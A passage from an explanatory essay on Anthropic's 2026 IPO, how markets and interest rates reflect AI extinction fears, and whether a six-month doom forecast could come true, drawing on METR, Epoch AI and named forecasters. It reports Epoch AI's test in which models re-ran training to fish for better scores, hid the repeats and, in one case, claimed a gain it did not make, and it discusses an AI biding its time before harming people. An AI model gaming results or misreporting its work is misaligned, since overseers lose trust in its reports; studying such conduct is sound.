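- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Zarkesh's letter later supported the second charge from inside the company, and the bill that Politico published in October gives some support to the third. The first is the most relevant to investors. If AI could do Anthropic's research, the company might leave its rivals far behind and make enormous profits. Its staff also connect this development with extinction more often than any other. An honest prospectus would have to describe it as both an opportunity and a danger, so doing so doesn't prove bad faith. It is harder for Anthropic to explain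 why it was pursuing something it considered so dangerous. The usual answer is the argument about rivals that Shaughnessy gave.

The signatories ask people to reject what they call Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. Their statement includes no condition that Anthropic could meet to win them over and no estimate of what the shares are worth. Some opponents of the sale made more personal objections, which Combs (2026) covered the same day in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*.

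Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but recognised the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good. Verdon, for example, wants AI to advance faster, while Tegmark wants it to stop. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrusted Anthropic, but it doesn't show how many experts expect AI to kill everyone.

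A person who objects on these grounds could still expect the shares to do well, because the objection is to what Anthropic would do with the money. A company that won the race to superintelligence might earn its shareholders large returns, even if the technology later killed them.

### The sale and the share price

Anthropic priced its IPO, the largest on record, at $83 a share on 18 November. The price was above the target range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*) and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Fortune). Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to DMNews, which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

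On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the final total was higher, at 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, because the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million at the offer price. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of these shares. This is weak evidence of whether staff wanted to sell, since companies usually restrict sales by employees for several months after an IPO.

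Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately, also at $83 a share. They had more reason to invest than most buyers because several of them supply chips or computing power to AI companies, and a well-funded Anthropic can buy more of both.

Trading began on 19 November at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The rest of the market fell, with the Dow Jones index down 1,100 points (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*).

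At the opening ceremony, Amodei repeated that Anthropic would pace its training for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe. He could promise this more easily than most chief executives because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Buyers knew, or could have known, that the company might delay a product they were counting on.

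| Date | Closing price | Compared with the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | about $88.90 | +7% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −1% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +46% |

Anthropic's shares fell on their second day of trading during a broad sell-off in AI shares, in which Nvidia lost 14%. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026) attributed the sell-off to doubts about the return on AI spending, problems at Nvidia, fear of higher interest rates and investors rushing out of crowded trades. But *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cathie Wood's firm ARK Invest bought $90.8 million of Anthropic shares. Wood described the market as "climbing a wall of worry", meaning that prices rise while investors are nervous.

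*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares dropped as low as $75.61 on 24 November before closing just under the offer price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. The analyst Dan Ives thought investors were taking their risks in other companies instead. None of these explanations mentions a warning about extinction.

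The shares recovered just as abruptly, gaining almost 11% on 27 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) recorded a larger rise on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, and the shares closed at a record the next day. The delay evidently didn't frighten many investors, though the timing doesn't prove that they liked it, so this case doesn't support the argument that the stock market would punish any lab for slowing down.

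By 3 December the price had reached $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) confirmed that this was another record close. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever their managers think about AI. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) puts the expected purchases at roughly $6 billion.

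### Why a high price does not show that buyers dismiss the warning

People who paid $121 for a share in Anthropic could still believe that its products might kill them. Selling the shares would not protect anyone, and if everyone dies, government bonds and cash will be as worthless as the shares.

Suppose an investor has $100 to put away for a year. She expects it to grow to $110 in Anthropic shares or $105 in a safe bond, and she is willing to accept the shares' extra uncertainty. She then learns of a 10% risk that AI kills everyone during the year, so she multiplies both results by 0.9, her chance of being alive to spend the money. The shares are now worth $99 to her on average and the bond $94.50. Because both values fall by a tenth, the shares are still ahead by the same proportion.

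The calculation changes if the danger threatens Anthropic but not the investor. Suppose there is no risk of extinction, but a 10% chance that Congress bans the company's main products and the shares become worthless. The shares are again worth $99 on average, but the bond still pays $105.

| What the investor expects | $100 in shares | $100 in a bond |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | $110 | $105 |
| 10% risk of extinction | $99 | $94.50 |
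| 10% risk that a ban ruins Anthropic | $99 | $105 |

An investor who cares only about money should therefore worry more about a ban than about the end of the world. If Anthropic's shares fell after the next alarming resignation, it would most likely be because traders expected stricter laws. A rise would be equally hard to interpret.

Belief in the danger could even make the shares more attractive, because a very powerful AI is both more dangerous and more profitable. A sceptic who thinks AI is ordinary software with no chance of killing anyone might expect $100 of Anthropic shares to be worth $105 in a year. A second investor, who thinks superintelligence is coming, might see a 10% risk that it kills everyone and expect the shares to double if it doesn't. On average his $100 becomes 0.9 × $200, or $180, so he would pay much more for the shares than the sceptic would.

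A high price can also reflect a shortage of shares. Few companies whose main business is frontier AI have listed their shares, and OpenAI does not plan to do so until 2027. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He stands to gain from saying so, but the 34% jump at the start of trading suggests that he was right, at least about that day.

An investor who refuses to buy Anthropic's shares because of safety concerns has to justify that on grounds other than her own returns. Her $100 is too small to change the risk noticeably, and she faces that risk whether or not she owns the shares. As DMNews put it, "Nobody can buy out of the downside." But the IPO buyers together gave Anthropic about $91.6 billion, which it can spend on larger models or safety research. People who think the company makes a catastrophe more likely have a moral reason not to contribute, much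 as some investors avoid tobacco companies they expect to be profitable. People who bought shares later paid other investors instead of Anthropic, so their money helped the company less.

### What interest rates can show

Share prices are a poor guide to extinction risk because they reflect how investors value one investment against another. Interest rates are more promising because they reflect the choice between spending money now and saving it, and people who may not be alive next year have less reason to save.

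In the earlier example of the $105 bond, a lender who sees a 10% risk of extinction but still wants $105 on average must ask for a payment P that satisfies 0.9 × P = 105. P is about $116.70, so the interest rate rises from 5% to nearly 17%. If many people thought the risk was that high, borrowers would have to offer such rates to attract lenders.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They started from a standard formula in economics for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

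r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Unaligned AI would raise δ, while aligned AI could raise g enormously. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save today, so real interest rates should rise in either case.

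They compared countries to check that the growth part of the formula works in practice, and found that real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, aligned or not, within thirty years.

The method is much better at detecting expected growth than a moderate risk of death. With γ at 1, the formula would add 28 percentage points to the real rate if investors expected growth of 30% a year instead of 2%. Hubinger's 10% risk over a decade, or roughly 1% a year, would add only about one point, and interest rates move that much for ordinary reasons. In November 2026, for example, The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that markets were pricing in a 94% chance of a rise in US rates in December, while investors waited for new inflation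 figures.

If investors had taken the six-month remark literally, interest rates would have risen sharply. A lender who normally wanted $102.50 back on a six-month loan of $100 would have had to ask for $205 if he thought there was a 50% chance that nobody would be alive in six months. No such rates appeared in the autumn. Bond investors as a group did not believe what the dinner guest seemed to believe, although they may have known less about AI than he did.

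*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each new model made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. In the paper's model, the falls mean that investors expected slower consumption growth, thought explosive growth and extinction less likely, or both.

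Those two years had few major releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks, so the estimates could partly reflect events unrelated to AI. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. Neither study covers the period after Coxon's thread.

Even a perfect study would measure only the beliefs of people with enough money to move the bond market. A few thousand frightened researchers could not move it, and they would find it hard to act on their fears. Banks seldom make large loans to people who plan to spend the money and expect never to repay it. A bet on higher interest rates would help the researchers only if other investors became frightened soon enough for them to use the winnings. Investors can estimate the odds of a company's bankruptcy because they trade contracts that pay out when it defaults, and one measure in October put CoreWeave's odds at 60% within five years.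 A similar contract on human extinction would not work because nobody would be alive to collect.

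## The six-month forecast and the record up to December 2026

The researcher's six months had not run out by 5 December 2026. Counted from the episode's release, they end on 9 April 2027 at the latest. The literal forecast was wrong if people are still alive on 10 April. If he only meant that recursive self-improvement would begin, people may still be arguing in summer 2027 about whether he was right, because they would first have to agree on what counts as a beginning.

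For the literal forecast to come true, AI would have to do AI research without human help, and that research would have to lead quickly to superintelligence. The resulting system would have to pursue aims its developers did not intend and have the means and opportunity to kill everyone. All of this would have to happen within the 125 days that were left on 5 December. There is a good deal of evidence about AI research but very little about how an AI would kill eight billion people.

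### How long a task AI can finish

The usual measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, relating the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, such a curve can take this form:

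chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long as the horizon.

The horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Six more months at that rate would give:

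27 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 86 hours

That is about two working weeks, but the six months would end on 20 May, well after the deadline. By 9 April the figure would be about 65 hours. The labs also have better private models, and the dinner guest may have used one. If his company's private models were one doubling ahead of the public ones, they would reach about 130 hours by the deadline. Public models would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until the autumn of 2028.

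The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between the people METR tested, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This would shift the trend by only about four months, which matters little to a forecast for 2030 but a lot to one for April 2027.

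The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

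In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalled predicting in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered her prediction much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her prediction, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

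A horizon of 86 hours would mean that a model completed half of the software tasks in a set that take a skilled person two weeks. That would not give it the power to end the world. If a plan needed ten such tasks in a row and the model had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent can beat those odds when it can check its work and try again, as it can with most software, but a plot against humanity would allow few retries because people would notice the failures and respond. The horizon also measures how hard tasks are rather than how much harm they could do, so a model with a short horizon might still carry out a damaging cyberattack, and one that could build a large accounting system unaided might have no way to hurt anybody.

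The tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal AI use. According to the extrapolation for 1 September, the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

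The gap is so large that the two methods probably measure different things. Employees may give a model vague or impossible requests that METR would leave out, and the model fails for reasons that have little to do with how long the task is. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, where the dinner guest worked, because the company had not published comparable figures. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "can replace an employee for three days".

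Mathematics advanced faster than almost anyone expected. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation. Earlier that month, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

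These results are strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly, and they make it hard to argue that AI only recombines what people already know, or that a problem experts have failed to solve for decades will take AI years more. But a computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Much of AI research has no such check. A researcher has to choose which question to spend a month of expensive experiments on, and may not know for a long time whether the choice was good.

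### Whether AI can do AI research by itself

Epoch AI tested this directly and published a summary on 9 October, the day the Arrington interview came out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The group compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published the technique too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used for training, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

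OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous count gave 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from work outside the rules of the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance, although it reported that it had. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played down the repeats. Anyone using these models for research would have had to check every result, losing some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

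Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report. GPT-6 Astra scored the highest of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised in training. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the published result, so knowing the right idea wasn't enough. The test covered only one task about one technique, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". It is good evidence that AI could not replace human researchers in the autumn of 2026, but it does not rule out that AI will by the following spring.

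Other tests found a similar weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On Epoch AI's own office work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, the best models scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them.

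The best evidence for a short timeline comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

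Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR is independent and became more worried after seeing the data, which makes it easier to believe that someone with the same access every day could be very frightened without having lost his judgement.

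Forecasters changed their minds at once. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied.

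The forecasters' simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027 or the middle of 2028. But when they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's current estimate, the median date was February 2027, before the dinner guest's deadline. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a lower estimate of AI's contribution in May. So AI might be able to do AI research unaided by April, though that is not what these forecasters mainly expect.

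### From faster research to superintelligence

Automated research could still produce only steady improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling METR found is more impressive than it sounds. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Suppose each used to provide half of the yearly improvement. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

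0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Better algorithms in turn come from researchers and experiments, and the experiments need scarce chips. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of discovery is the square root of labour multiplied by experiments, so tripling the speed with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. After allowing for other assumptions and for researchers using up the easy ideas first, Cotra guesses that AI has already multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

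Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up makes the next come sooner, puts superintelligence within a year, by November 2027. By the same arithmetic, for progress to go four times as fast as before, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the original labour. AI may well provide that labour, since software is easy to copy, but it would have to do so with roughly the same chips.

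In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he previously thought. His view has changed less on whether it would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster even with a fixed supply of chips. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in chips refutes economists who thought a shortage of experiments would stop the process almost at once. The shortage could still limit it later, and the benefits of some algorithms may appear only in very large training runs.

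The forecast also leaves little time. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the four months left before the deadline would bring a year's worth of progress at the old pace. No past year has taken models from failing to match one recent research paper to far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, so progress would have to accelerate sharply during the winter. Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model until January, which would leave about three months for all of that model's training. The forecast could still come true if a rival built a superhuman model first, or if a lab made one by improving a model it had already trained.

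### Alignment and the means to kill everyone

A failure of alignment is the easiest step to believe. Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align even an AI that could replace their researchers. Epoch AI's test gave a small example of such a failure. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

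Cheating on a research task is far less serious than killing someone, and most current models behave well most of the time. People who study AI risk disagree about whether a far more capable system would still behave well, and this is one of their main disagreements. In the short run, this kind of misbehaviour also helps the optimists, because a lab whose AI models fake their research results will make slower progress towards superintelligence.

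The last step has the least evidence. A hostile superintelligence might design a disease, seize weapons or do something nobody has thought of, and people are by definition badly placed to predict its plan. But it would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories and to make repairs. An AI that killed everyone in April 2027 would probably stop running soon afterwards unless robots could take over this work. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Robots at that level could not maintain a power grid. An AI with almost any goal would therefore do better to wait, behave well and let people build it more robots.

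This argument assumes that the AI plans sensibly and wants to keep running. An AI with stranger aims might not care what happened afterwards, and a person might use a capable model to make a weapon that spread beyond anyone's control. The chance is therefore above zero, but nothing in the public record suggests that either scenario is likely by April.

### What named forecasters expect

Erdil debated the timing with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, in Patel's (2026) episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

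Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently become less sceptical. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, suggesting a test of whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", and gives it a 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

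| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all of a lab's researchers | during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Hassabis | AGI | late 2028 to late 2029 |
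| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

Every date in the table is for a capability, not for extinction, which would have to come later and might not come at all. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. If that means a 55% chance, spread evenly over the year, the chance of it happening before 9 April is about 15%. Full automation is only the first thing the dinner guest's forecast needs, and the rest would have to follow within weeks.

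Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress, including those of professional forecasters and his own, which is evidence against the idea that people in AI always exaggerate. Company leaders were the main exception, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the dinner guest meant the start of recursive self-improvement and was as optimistic about speed as those leaders, it would come between April 2027 and April 2028, which is close to what Lifland and colleagues expect. Todd's rule comes from predictions about AI capabilities, so it can't be applied to a prediction that everyone will die.

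No named forecaster appears to have predicted extinction by April 2027. Mowshowitz comes close. He writes that full recursive self-improvement, if it arrives within a year, would probably cause everyone to die, but he gives no date for the deaths and lists several ways the process could stall or stop. Patel opened the debate by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying, "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He expects that people will lose control to misaligned AIs in that time unless the companies slow down substantially.
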